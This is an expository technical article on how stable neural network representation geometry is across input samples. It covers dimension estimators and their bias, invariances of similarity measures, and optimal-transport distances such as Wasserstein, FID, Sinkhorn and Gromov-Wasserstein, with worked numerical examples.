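# Measuring the stability of neural network representation geometry across input samples

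## What it means for activation geometry to be stable across inputs

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. A layer with d neurons therefore maps each input, such as an image or a prompt, to a point in d-dimensional space. A sample of n inputs gives n points, called an activation cloud. To learn what a layer represents, researchers often study the cloud's arrangement, or representation geometry, which includes which inputs are close together, in which directions the points spread, and whether they form clusters. For example, if prompts about medicine are close to one another and far from prompts about sport, that is evidence that the layer separates topics.

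Researchers draw conclusions about a network from its activations on a sample of n inputs. Another sample would give a different cloud of activations, and the geometry is stable across inputs to the extent that the new cloud would lead to the same conclusion. Researchers have proposed many ways to test this, but they disagree partly about statistics and partly about which experiment "stability" refers to.

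### From one sample to a population

A layer's activations form a matrix X with n rows and d columns. Row i holds the layer's response to input i, and column j holds the activation of neuron j on every input. In an image model, each image gives one row. A language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the researcher has to decide how to represent the prompt as a single vector. Many use the last token's vector, because in a model that processes text left to right, only the final position has access to the whole prompt. Others average over all positions, which gives a different set of points from the same text.

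Suppose the inputs are random draws from some distribution P, for instance all English Wikipedia paragraphs. The layer is a fixed function f, and applying it to these inputs gives a distribution of activations in d-dimensional space, called the pushforward of P. The population geometry is the geometry of that whole distribution, and the matrix X contains n draws from it. Every distance or dimension computed from X is an estimate of a population value, with an error that depends on n. The population value depends on both f and P, so a description of the geometry of layer 12 is incomplete unless it specifies the input distribution.

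A few standard quantities summarise the cloud. The distance between inputs i and j is ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, where xᵢ is row i of X. The n × n Gram matrix G = XXᵀ holds the inner product of every pair of rows, and it determines all the distances because ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Gᵢᵢ + Gⱼⱼ − 2Gᵢⱼ. Since each row of G corresponds to an input, comparing two Gram matrices entry by entry requires the same inputs in both. The d × d covariance matrix, XᵀX/n after subtracting each column's mean, describes how the neurons vary together. Comparing two covariance matrices entry by entry requires the same neurons in both.

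The intrinsic dimension of a cloud is the number of directions in which it really varies, which is often far below d. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use a formal definition based on the probability of landing in a small ball of radius r around a point. If that probability shrinks like rᵏ as r goes to zero, the dimension at that point is k. Halving the radius therefore halves the probability on a line and quarters it on a surface. The popular TwoNN estimator uses the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With estimators of this type, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports intrinsic dimensions of 5 to 38 in models whose layers have 768 to 4,096 neurons, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a peak of about 19 to 22 in all six models it covers,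 which is 1 to 3% of the layer width.

These estimates are probably not the true intrinsic dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer show that TwoNN and related estimators underestimate the dimension, and that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. The estimates are also unreliable for comparing layers, although researchers had usually argued that a lower bound was good enough for that. Almost all network layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning that they can stretch distances only by a bounded factor, and such maps cannot raise the dimension. The true dimension can therefore only fall or stay level from layer to layer, yet the published estimates typically rise through the early layers, so they do not track the true dimension even with a constant offset. The estimate of about 20 across models of quite different widths may be a repeatable result about nearest-neighbour distances, and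 it may depend as much on the estimator as on the models.

The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², is a more global count of dimensions. The λ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the cloud's principal directions. The ratio equals k when k of these directions have equal variance and the rest have none. It can differ from the intrinsic dimension of the same cloud. For example, points along a coiled wire have intrinsic dimension one but spread out in three directions.

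### Bias and variance

If we repeat a measurement on many fresh samples of n inputs, its bias is the average error of the results, and its variance is their average squared distance from their own mean. The mean squared error is the bias squared plus the variance.

The participation ratio gives a clean example. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for what happens when a researcher simply plugs a finite sample into the formula. If the sample includes every neuron in the layer, it reduces to

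1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/truth.

If the true value is 50 and the sample contains 50 inputs, the estimate will average about 25. If five repetitions give 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27, their variance is 2, the bias is −25, and the mean squared error is 627, nearly all of it from bias. The close agreement between repetitions would make the measurement look reliable, even though the estimates average half the true value. Agreement between samples of equal size is evidence of low variance, but not of low bias. Varying the sample size does reveal the bias, since the estimate rises to about 45 with 450 inputs.

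The error comes from pairing inputs with themselves. For a centred cloud, the participation ratio also equals (ΣGᵢᵢ)²/ΣGᵢⱼ², and the sum in the denominator includes n terms with i = j. These terms are large even when the inputs are unrelated, and their share of the sum shrinks only as n grows. Chun and colleagues correct for this by averaging only over distinct inputs, and over distinct neurons when a recording contains just some of the neurons. They tried the correction on the language model Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the plug-in estimate was far too low, but it still showed dimensionality rising and falling across layers.

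Bias can also be upward. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes a participation ratio from vectors that are averages over many contexts of a token. The noise that remains after averaging adds a little variance in every direction, which inflates the ratio. The noise level differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, so differences between models partly reflected differences in bias. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two disjoint halves and using the covariance between them, since noise that is independent in the two halves cancels on average.

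Reducing an estimator's bias tends to increase its variance. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues, 2020) uses cross-validation to obtain unbiased distances between brain activity patterns, but this makes the estimates more variable. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) finds that the usual plug-in estimators have low variance but are biased, and offers an alternative with an explicitly adjustable tradeoff between bias and variance.

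### Four experiments called stability tests

Researchers use "stability" for at least four kinds of experiment. A comparison of two clouds of activation vectors is paired if every point in one cloud has a counterpart in the other, and unpaired if the clouds come from different inputs with no correspondence. Two clouds share coordinates if column j of each activation matrix corresponds to the same neuron.

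| Experiment | Points paired | Coordinates shared | Meaning of a large difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two disjoint samples from one input distribution | No | Yes | The sample is too small for the measure |
| Samples from two input distributions | No | Yes | The geometry depends on the inputs, if the difference exceeds sampling noise |
| The same inputs before and after a perturbation | Yes | Yes | The layer responds to whatever the perturbation altered |
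| The same inputs through two subsets of neurons | Yes | No | The neurons do not carry the geometry redundantly |

When two samples come from the same distribution, their population geometry is identical, so any distance between their activation clouds is error. The experiment therefore gives a baseline for how large a difference arises when nothing has changed. A researcher needs this baseline before interpreting a difference between, say, news articles and computer code at the same sample size.

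The real dependence of activation geometry on the inputs can be large. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) measured participation ratios for DINOv2, a family of vision models, on several image collections. The family averaged 99.0 on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 16.1 on EuroSAT (satellite images). The CIFAR-10 average was the highest of 36 model families, but a researcher who had only the satellite images would have described the DINOv2 models as using few dimensions.

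Perturbation experiments are harder to interpret than the table suggests, because even a harmless perturbation moves the points somewhat. The distance they move has to be compared with a reference distance. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) includes such a comparison in its definition, calling a feature invariant if paraphrases of a sentence land close together while sentences with other meanings stay apart. Without the second condition, a layer that mapped every input to the same point would pass.

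*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes this type of comparison for Qwen2-7B, using correct and incorrect answers to 817 questions, each phrased in five ways. The variance between correct and incorrect answers was 4,223.64, about 17 times the variance between phrasings of an answer (242.80). However, the rewordings were mild ("The answer is: ...", "Simply put, ..."). The variances were also measured in a subspace fitted to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the ratio could well be much smaller in the full activation space. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites which preserve meaning shifted the geometry strongly, sometimes more than edits which change it. It concludes that such edits mix content with surface form, so the size of the shift does not isolate an effect of meaning.

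Stability across inputs can also depend on layer depth. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fits a transformation from the activations under one question to the activations under another. It then tests whether a transformation fitted on a paraphrased question also predicts the activations for the original wording on held-out stimuli, with a fit on the original wording as the ceiling. In one of its two settings, the paraphrase fits came close to the ceiling in all but the earliest layers. In the other, they approached it mainly in the deeper layers. An early layer may fail a paraphrase test simply because it is processing the specific words.

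Unlike the other experiments, the neuron split tests whether a layer's geometry is consistent across its neurons. Raju computes pairwise distances between n inputs using a random half of the layer's neurons, repeats this with the other half, and checks whether the two sets of distances agree. Both halves use the same inputs, so any peculiarity of the sample appears in both and cannot cause disagreement by itself. A layer could therefore score very well and still show a different geometry on another sample of inputs.

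### Which changes should count

A measure is invariant to a transformation if applying that transformation to the activations leaves its value unchanged. Four transformations matter most:

- A shift adds the same vector to every point. Distances stay the same, but angles measured from the origin change.
- Scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number, which preserves angles and multiplies all distances.
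- A permutation reorders the neurons and changes neither distances nor angles.
- A rotation turns the whole cloud about the origin (the term usually includes reflections). It also preserves distances and angles, but it mixes the neurons, so that each new coordinate is a blend of old ones.

In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) say that researchers should choose a measure that is invariant to exactly those transformations they consider irrelevant.

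There is a strong case for ignoring rotation when comparing two separately trained networks, because neuron 7 in one has no relation to neuron 7 in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued for invariance to rotation and uniform scaling. It also introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to the study of neural networks. CKA scores how well two representations agree on the similarities among the same inputs. The paper argued against invariance to every invertible linear map, which some earlier researchers had wanted on the grounds that the next layer's weights could undo such a map. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, as with 4,096 neurons and a few hundred prompts, a measure with that invariance gives the same score to every activation matrix of full rank.

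When two samples pass through the same layer, their coordinates correspond, so a rotation between them can matter. Take a layer with two neurons and a sample of four inputs whose activations are (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A second sample has activations (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Rotating the first set of activations by 90 degrees gives the second, so no rotation-invariant measure can distinguish them. Yet the variance of the first neuron drops from 2 to 0.5, and the next layer, whose weights have not rotated, receives different inputs. Centring the activations can also hide a change if the two samples differ mainly in their means.

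In experiments on small image networks, *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that networks trained from different starting points do not end up with aligned neurons. It also found that retraining the layers above could not undo a random rotation of a trained layer's activations, and that the error rose about as much as if the layers below had never been trained. For comparisons between networks, *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) uses a measure that ignores the order of the neurons but changes when activations are rotated, since many different sets of single-neuron responses can produce the same geometry.

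Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is an intermediate case, because the tuned version starts from the original's weights and probably keeps much of its coordinate system. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) claims that rotation-invariant measures miss reorganisation in such models. Across 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, it reports an average change of 25.1% with its own measure and 12.9% with CKA. These figures do not support the claim about rotation, because the paper's measure, as used here, compares cosine distances computed from all the neurons, and a rotation leaves those distances unchanged. The gap must have another cause, perhaps that the paper's measure correlates ranks of distances, whereas CKA gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance.

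Researchers have developed three approaches to these experiments. Optimal-transport distances, such as the Wasserstein distance, measure how far points must move, at minimum, to turn one cloud into another, and they work on unpaired samples. Scores on shared inputs, such as CKA and correlations between representational dissimilarity matrices (RDMs, tables of pairwise distances), need paired points but not shared coordinates. Feature-split stability is the agreement between RDMs from two halves of one layer's neurons. Researchers mainly disagree about how much of a measured difference is sampling noise, and whether that noise becomes unmanageable in high dimensions. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves that for an unnormalised relative of CKA the error bound does not worsen with the dimension of the input space, but it is unclear how far this result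 extends to other measures. Researchers also don't yet know how much the conclusion depends on the choice of inputs, or whether a high stability score predicts anything useful for interpretability work.

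## Comparing activation distributions with optimal transport

Suppose a researcher passes 1,000 news articles and 1,000 computer programs through the same layer. No article corresponds to a particular program, so subtracting one activation matrix from the other row by row would be meaningless. Optimal transport avoids this problem by treating each activation cloud as a pile of material and finding the way to move one pile onto the other with the least effort. The idea goes back to 1781, when Gaspard Monge considered how to fill a ditch from a pile of sand.

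Take n points x₁, ..., xₙ in one cloud and m points y₁, ..., yₘ in the other. Each point in the first cloud holds a mass of 1/n, and each point in the second has to receive 1/m. A coupling, or transport plan, is an n × m table P in which Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ. No entry is negative, each row sums to 1/n and each column to 1/m. The p-Wasserstein distance, for p ≥ 1, is the cost of the best plan:

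Wₚ = min over P of (Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the average distance the mass travels, while p = 2 gives long moves more weight. The definition is the same for continuous distributions, except that the coupling is a joint distribution instead of a table.

### The case for transport distances

A Wasserstein distance doesn't require paired inputs, so it can compare disjoint samples from one source or samples of two kinds of text. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) proves that the distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It will therefore be positive for two sets of activations that have the same mean and covariance but different clusters.

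The Wasserstein distance Wₚ has the same units as distances in activation space. If every activation shifts by the same vector v, Wₚ equals the length of v for every p. A researcher can therefore compare Wₚ with other lengths in the same layer, such as the typical distance between two inputs. The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence and total variation distance do not allow this. When two samples have no points in common, as is usual with activations, the divergence is infinite and the total variation distance takes its maximum value, however close the points are. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022) reject both measures on similar grounds in *Representational Dissimilarity Metric Spaces for Stochastic Neural Networks*.

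A small W₁ also limits how much can change later in the network. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its outputs never differ by more than the distance between its inputs. Chewi and colleagues show that W₁ is at most ε exactly when the average of every 1-Lipschitz function differs by at most ε between the two distributions. A linear probe (a linear readout trained on activations) is 1-Lipschitz if its weight vector has length one. So if W₁ between the articles and the programs is 0.3, the average output of any such probe differs by at most 0.3 between them. This bound applies only to averages, so the probe's output on an individual input could still be very different.

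Because the distance does not require paired points, it cannot detect changes in which input produced which point. If a perturbation made the medical prompts and the sports prompts exchange places, the cloud would be the same and the distance would be zero. The distance also combines changes in the clusters' positions with changes in the share of inputs in each cluster. Suppose a cloud has two tight clusters 10 units apart, and the share of inputs in the first rises from 50% to 60% while neither cluster moves. A tenth of the mass has to travel 10 units, so W₁ is 1, and W₂ is 10 × √0.1, or about 3.2. A researcher who only cares about where the clusters are should therefore keep the mix of inputs fixed.

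### Computing the distance between two samples

The total cost and the constraints are linear in the entries of P, so finding the best plan is a linear program. When the two samples are the same size, some best plan sends each point to exactly one partner. The textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) derives this from the fact that the set of plans is a polytope whose corners are the one-to-one matchings, and a linear cost always reaches its minimum at a corner. The problem is then the classical assignment problem of pairing n workers with n jobs at the lowest total cost.

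If the samples differ in size, some points have to split their mass. This splitting is limited because some optimal plan has at most n + m − 1 non-zero entries, as Vayer (2026) proves in *On sparsity, extremal structure, and monotonicity properties of Wasserstein and Gromov-Wasserstein*.

For two samples of n inputs each, standard exact optimal transport algorithms take time that grows roughly as n³, and the table of distances between their activations has n² entries. With 50,000 inputs in each sample, that table has 2.5 billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes at double precision.

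The problem is much easier in one dimension. The best plan matches the smallest value in one sample with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on, because uncrossing two paths never increases the total distance. Finding this plan only requires sorting both samples, which takes time proportional to n log n for samples of n values.

Suppose a layer has a single neuron, and three samples of three inputs each produce the activations A = {0, 1, 4}, B = {2, 3, 6} and C = {1, 2, 3}. From A to B, the sorted matching is 0→2, 1→3 and 4→6, so W₁ is 2. From A to C, it is 0→1, 1→2 and 4→3, so W₁ is 1. Within each comparison, every point moves the same distance, so Wₚ is the same for every p. By this measure, C is closer to A than B is, although B is an exact copy of A moved two units to the right.

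Optimal transport distances can be slow to compute. In high dimensions, the distance between two samples from the same distribution can also stay well above zero unless the samples contain an impractical number of inputs. Researchers have turned to approximations because of both problems.

### The Gaussian closed form and FID

One approximation replaces each cloud with a Gaussian distribution that has the same mean and covariance. To see why this helps, take any coupling of two random vectors X and Y with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂. The average squared distance between them is

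E‖X − Y‖² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr K,

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and K is the cross-covariance, which measures how X and Y vary together. The first three terms are the same for every coupling. Minimising the cost therefore means making tr K as large as possible. In one dimension K cannot exceed σ₁σ₂, the product of the two standard deviations, so the minimum is

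W₂² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)².

In d dimensions the largest possible value of tr K is tr (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½, where the power ½ is a matrix square root, and two Gaussians always have a coupling that reaches it. The squared distance then splits into a term for the means and a term for the covariances. The covariance term is the squared Bures distance, which Duong and colleagues write as the minimum of ‖Σ₁^½ − Σ₂^½U‖² over all rotations U. They warn that rotating one of the clouds still changes the distance, because the minimisation only selects the best coupling.

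For samples A and B the formula gives 2, which is correct. For A and C the means are 1.67 and 2 and the standard deviations are 1.70 and 0.82, so it gives 0.94, whereas the true value is 1. The formula never overestimates the distance, because no coupling of clouds with the same means and covariances has a larger tr K than the Gaussian one, but it can greatly underestimate it. For example, a neuron that takes the values −1 and 1 equally often and a neuron whose activations follow a standard normal distribution both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives 0, but W₂ is about 0.64. A large Gaussian distance therefore shows that two clouds differ, but clouds with a small Gaussian distance may still differ, for example because one has clusters that the other lacks.

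The best-known use of the formula is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely the output of an image generator resembles real photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Pass 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images through Inception-V3, a network trained to classify photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection.
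2. Take the 2,048 activations in the penultimate layer for each image.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of each set of activations.
4. Compute ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½), which is the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians.

FID compares two input distributions in one layer, where they share coordinates, and does not require paired images. The calculation uses about 2.1 million distinct covariance entries for each set of images and needs no table of distances between images. Its value depends on the number of images, so FIDs from samples of different sizes are not comparable.

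Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tested whether a lower FID means better images. They generated 250,000 images of faces and drew 50,000 of them with sampling probabilities optimised to lower the FID, which fell by 68%, from 5.63 to 1.82. When they computed the same distance with activations from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 4%, from 2.90 to 2.78. The selection had brought the images much closer to the real ones in Inception-V3's activation space without making the faces noticeably better. Heat maps showed that FID depended more on areas outside the face, where the classifier found objects such as bow ties and seat belts.

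This is a serious problem for ranking image generators, where the activations are only a means of judging the images. It matters less to someone studying Inception-V3 itself, because the activation distributions did become more similar in mean and covariance. But a transport distance in one layer is weak evidence of how much the inputs differ in any other sense.

### The Sinkhorn and sliced versions

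Another approximation keeps all the points but adds a penalty ε Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ to the transport cost, which favours plans that spread mass over many pairs. The best plan then has the form Pᵢⱼ = uᵢKᵢⱼvⱼ, where Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ᵖ/ε) and the u and v are positive scaling factors. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by rescaling the rows of the table so that each sums to 1/n, then the columns so that each sums to 1/m, and repeating until both conditions hold. One pass takes about n × m operations. Chewi and colleagues credit Marco Cuturi with bringing optimal transport into machine learning by showing that this method is efficient.

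The penalty makes the plan spread each point's mass over several points, so a cloud has a positive transport cost to itself. For the cloud {0, 1}, with squared distances and ε = 1, the plan leaves about 73% of the mass in place and swaps the other 27% between the two points, at a cost of 0.27. The usual correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each cloud's cost to itself from the cost between the two clouds, so it is zero for identical clouds.

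Even after this correction, the choice of ε affects what the measure can detect. As ε grows, the plan approaches one that pairs points at random, and the corrected cost approaches

E‖X − Y‖ᵖ − ½E‖X − X′‖ᵖ − ½E‖Y − Y′‖ᵖ,

where X and X′ are independent draws from one cloud and Y and Y′ from the other. Apart from a square root, this is the energy distance, which Duong and colleagues offer as an alternative to the Wasserstein distance. With p = 1 it still depends on the whole distribution. With p = 2 everything cancels except ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖², so a heavily blurred comparison with squared costs registers only a difference in means. For A and C it gives a distance of 1/3, where the true W₂ is 1. Squared costs are common and ε has no natural value, so a Sinkhorn result is hard to interpret unless the researcher reports ε relative to the typical cost between two points.

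The sliced Wasserstein distance reduces optimal transport to one dimension, where it is easy to compute. The method projects every point onto a random unit vector θ, sorts both sets of projections and computes the one-dimensional distance Wₚ between them. It then averages Wₚᵖ over many such directions and takes the p-th root. With M directions, the projections take time proportional to Mnd and the sorting takes time proportional to Mn log n, so the method is practical for large samples.

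Sliced Wasserstein distances can in principle distinguish any two different distributions, because the distributions must differ in some of their projections. But a random direction in a wide layer is nearly perpendicular to any particular difference. If one cloud is a copy of the other shifted by v, the average squared shift along a random direction is ‖v‖²/d, where d is the number of neurons. A shift of length 10 in a layer with 4,096 neurons therefore gives a sliced W₂ of 10/64, or about 0.16. Multiplying by √d recovers the length of a pure shift. Other differences have no fixed conversion, because points are matched separately in each direction, and a rearrangement can require little movement in every slice but much more in the full space. This makes sliced distances harder to interpret in the units of the activations, and comparing them between layers of different widths is risky.

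The number of directions, M, also matters. Sarkar, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relation-Aware Slicing in Cross-Domain Alignment* that many random directions are uninformative and that M should be large compared with d. Some variants look for the single direction with the largest distance, which requires an extra optimisation. Because the matchings differ from slice to slice, no version of the method provides an overall plan showing where each point went.

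### Gromov-Wasserstein: clouds without shared coordinates

All of these distances require the two clouds to share coordinates. For two separately trained networks, or two layers of different widths, ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖ has no meaning. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance instead compares distances within one cloud to distances within the other. In the form that Soh (2026), in *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices*, gives for finite samples, it is

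GWₚ = min over P of ½ (Σ |d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − d(yₖ, yₗ)|ᵖ Pᵢₖ Pⱼₗ)^(1/p),

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. A plan is good if, whenever it sends xᵢ to yₖ and xⱼ to yₗ, the distance between the first two is close to the distance between the last two. Shifts, rotations and permutations of the neurons therefore leave the value unchanged, but uniform scaling changes it unless the researcher normalises the distances first.

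The result is zero for A and B because matching each point with its shifted copy preserves the three distances in A, which are 1, 3 and 4. The distances in C are 1, 1 and 2, so no matching between A and C can preserve them and the result must be positive. With p = 2 we can compute it by hand. Vayer shows that some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching whenever the objective is concave, which it is for p = 2 and points on a line, so we only need to check the six possible matchings. The best is the sorted one, which pairs the distances 1, 3 and 4 with 1, 1 and 2. The squared differences are 0, 4 and 4. Each pair of points occurs twice in the sum with weight 1/9, so the result is ½√(16/9), or 2/3.

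| Comparison | Wasserstein distance | Gromov-Wasserstein distance (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A = {0, 1, 4} and B = {2, 3, 6} | 2 | 0 |
| A = {0, 1, 4} and C = {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 2/3 |

So C is closer to A under the Wasserstein distance, and B is closer under the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. They differ because the Wasserstein distance compares the values that the next layer's weights receive, which are very different in A and B, while the Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares only the arrangement of the inputs, which is identical. Subtracting each sample's mean would remove the disagreement here, because W₁ would then be 0 from A to B and 0.89 from A to C. Centring does not remove the effect of a rotation. In the earlier example of four activations and their copies rotated by 90 degrees, both clouds already have mean zero, but the Wasserstein distance between them is 1 and the Gromov-Wasserstein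 distance is 0.

The main drawback of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is that it is hard to compute. The transport plan appears twice in each term, so the problem is quadratic instead of linear. *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (Kravtsova, 2024) proves that the problem is non-convex for any two finite clouds, so a search can stop at a plan that is better than all nearby plans but not the best overall.

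Researchers had long described the Gromov–Wasserstein problem as NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm is likely to solve every instance in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026) argues that nobody had correctly proved this and gives a proof for every p ≥ 1. Soh gives a simpler proof for p = 2. It turns a network of n towns and roads into one cloud of points and a circular tour into another, so that the best transport plan between them shows whether the roads allow a tour that visits every town once, a classic NP-hard question. Soh's clouds lie in Euclidean space, as activation clouds do, so the problem is still NP-hard when restricted to such clouds. These are worst-case results, however, and real activations may well be easier.

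A search for the best matching can go wrong even on A and B. The reversed matching 0→6, 1→3, 4→2 changes two of the three distances by 2, which gives a value of 2/3. Shifting a little mass towards any other matching increases the value, so a solver that starts there and only accepts improvements stays there. It returns 2/3 for two clouds whose true distance is zero, which is also the correct value for A and C.

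Soh notes that the common solvers find only local or approximate solutions. Methods based on semidefinite programming often find the true minimum and can certify it, but they require far more computation. Any valid plan gives a value at least as large as the minimum, so the usual solvers can overstate the distance but not understate it. A positive value between two samples could therefore come from a real difference in geometry, sampling noise or a poor search. Running the solver from several starting plans and keeping the lowest value reduces the search error but does not guarantee the minimum.

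Slicing helps less with the Gromov-Wasserstein distance than with the Wasserstein distance, because sorting does not always solve the one-dimensional problem exactly. *Sliced Gromov-Wasserstein* (2019) claimed that in one dimension either the sorted or the reversed matching is always optimal, which would have made each slice as fast to compute as sorting. *On Assignment Problems Related to Gromov-Wasserstein Distances on the Real Line* (2022) gives a counterexample. *Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2022) gives another and explains how it arises. The one-dimensional problem reduces to choosing a single number and then solving an ordinary transport problem, and the sorted and reversed matchings can be optimal only if the best number is at one end of its range. The first counterexample uses an artificial arrangement of points, and numerical tests suggest that one of the two matchings is often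 optimal, so sorting may still be a reasonable heuristic.

Another problem arises when the two clouds have no common coordinates, because the definition that Sarkar and colleagues use projects both clouds onto the same random direction. Rotating one cloud changes its projections and therefore the result, which removes the invariance that was the reason for choosing Gromov-Wasserstein.

### Noisy responses and trajectories

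So far each input has produced one point, but in some networks it produces a distribution of points. Neurons in a brain respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and some artificial networks, such as variational autoencoders, include random steps. Averaging over repetitions removes this noise, but it also discards the noise's shape, which affects how easily two inputs can be told apart.

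Duong and colleagues define stochastic shape metrics for this situation. The comparison is paired: both networks receive the same inputs. For each input z, the metric takes the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two networks' response distributions. It then averages the squared distances over the inputs and minimises over rotations T of one network's activation space:

d² = min over T of the average over z of W₂²(F(z), T G(z)),

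where F(z) and G(z) are the two response distributions. Transport takes place only within an input, from one network's responses to the other's. The method approximates each response distribution as a Gaussian because estimating a Wasserstein distance directly in high dimensions takes too many samples. As a result, it depends only on the mean and covariance of the noise. Without noise, it reduces to the Procrustes distance, which is the distance between two sets of paired points after the best rotation.

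Duong and colleagues tested the stochastic metric on 99 artificial networks with two neurons and five inputs. The networks had the same average responses apart from a random rotation, but their noise differed in scale and correlation. Measures that use only the average responses could not separate the networks, while the metric recovered the two-dimensional grid of scales and correlations used to generate them. Using only the covariances also failed, because a 90-degree rotation can turn a positive noise correlation into a negative one, and the means are needed to fix the orientation. In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, differences in covariance dominated the distances between sessions when the animals saw artificial gratings, but not when they saw natural scenes.

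In *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) compare whole trajectories of responses over time. They model each set of trajectories as a Gaussian process, so the activations at all time steps jointly follow one Gaussian distribution. They built three systems with different internal dynamics: one with two stable resting points, one with a line of them and one with a single resting point. They then tuned the inputs and the noise so that all three had the same average trajectory and the same covariance at each time step. Their optimal transport distance distinguished the systems, but the Procrustes distance and the stochastic shape metric could not, because neither uses the correlations between time steps.

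It also restricts which couplings are allowed. An ordinary Wasserstein distance between trajectories treats each one as a single long vector, so the matching at an early time can depend on what happens later. Suppose one process goes to +0.01 or −0.01 at the first step and then to +1 or −1 with the same sign. A second process stays at 0 for the first step and then goes to +1 or −1 at random. Pairing trajectories by where they end gives a W₂ of only 0.01, even though only the first process's outcome can be predicted from its first step. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues allow only causal couplings, in which the match at each step cannot use information about the other process's future. The final signs must then be matched at random, and the distance rises to about 1.4.

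Both extensions still depend on the choice of inputs. They average over the inputs z in the experiment, so a different set of images or tasks could give a different distance between the same two networks. Repeating each input more times would not reveal this dependence.

### Transporting neurons instead of inputs

The *Soft Matching Distance* paper applies the same mathematics to the columns of the activation matrix. Both networks process the same M inputs, and each neuron is treated as a point in M-dimensional space, with its responses to those inputs as coordinates. The distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of neurons, where each of the first network's Nₓ neurons has mass 1/Nₓ and each of the second network's Nᵧ neurons has mass 1/Nᵧ. The transport plan shows which neurons respond similarly across the two networks.

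If the networks have equal widths, at least one optimal plan matches their neurons one to one. Otherwise, a neuron can split its mass among several partners, and duplicating every neuron in a network leaves the distance unchanged. The plan must transport the full mass of every neuron in both networks. This constraint matters because without it, a wide network can appear similar to everything. That can happen with a simpler score that pairs each neuron with its most similar partner and averages the correlations. The paper gives an example in which two three-neuron networks score 0 with each other, but each scores 1 with the same six-neuron network.

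The method therefore needs shared inputs but not shared neurons, the opposite of an ordinary Wasserstein distance on activations. It cannot compare a layer's responses to two disjoint samples, because each coordinate of a neuron's vector would correspond to unrelated inputs in the two samples. To test whether the distance is stable across inputs, a researcher would have to compute it between two networks on one set of shared inputs, recompute it on a fresh set and compare the results.

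## Comparing the relations among shared inputs

Optimal transport involves finding which point in one cloud corresponds to which point in the other. When the same n inputs are passed through two networks, this correspondence is already known, because row i of each activation matrix is the response to input i. Comparing the clouds therefore doesn't require the search over transport plans that makes the Gromov-Wasserstein distance so hard to compute. Researchers can also detect when inputs have changed places within an otherwise identical cloud.

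The columns still don't correspond, since the networks have different neurons and perhaps different widths. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, faced this problem when comparing computational models with brain recordings, because it is unclear which model unit matches which recording channel. They compared relations among inputs instead. The resulting tables of pairwise distances, called RDMs, have the same size and row labels however many neurons each system has. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses this method to compare brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an image network. These measurements have no units in common, but each gives 276 distances between the same 24 objects.

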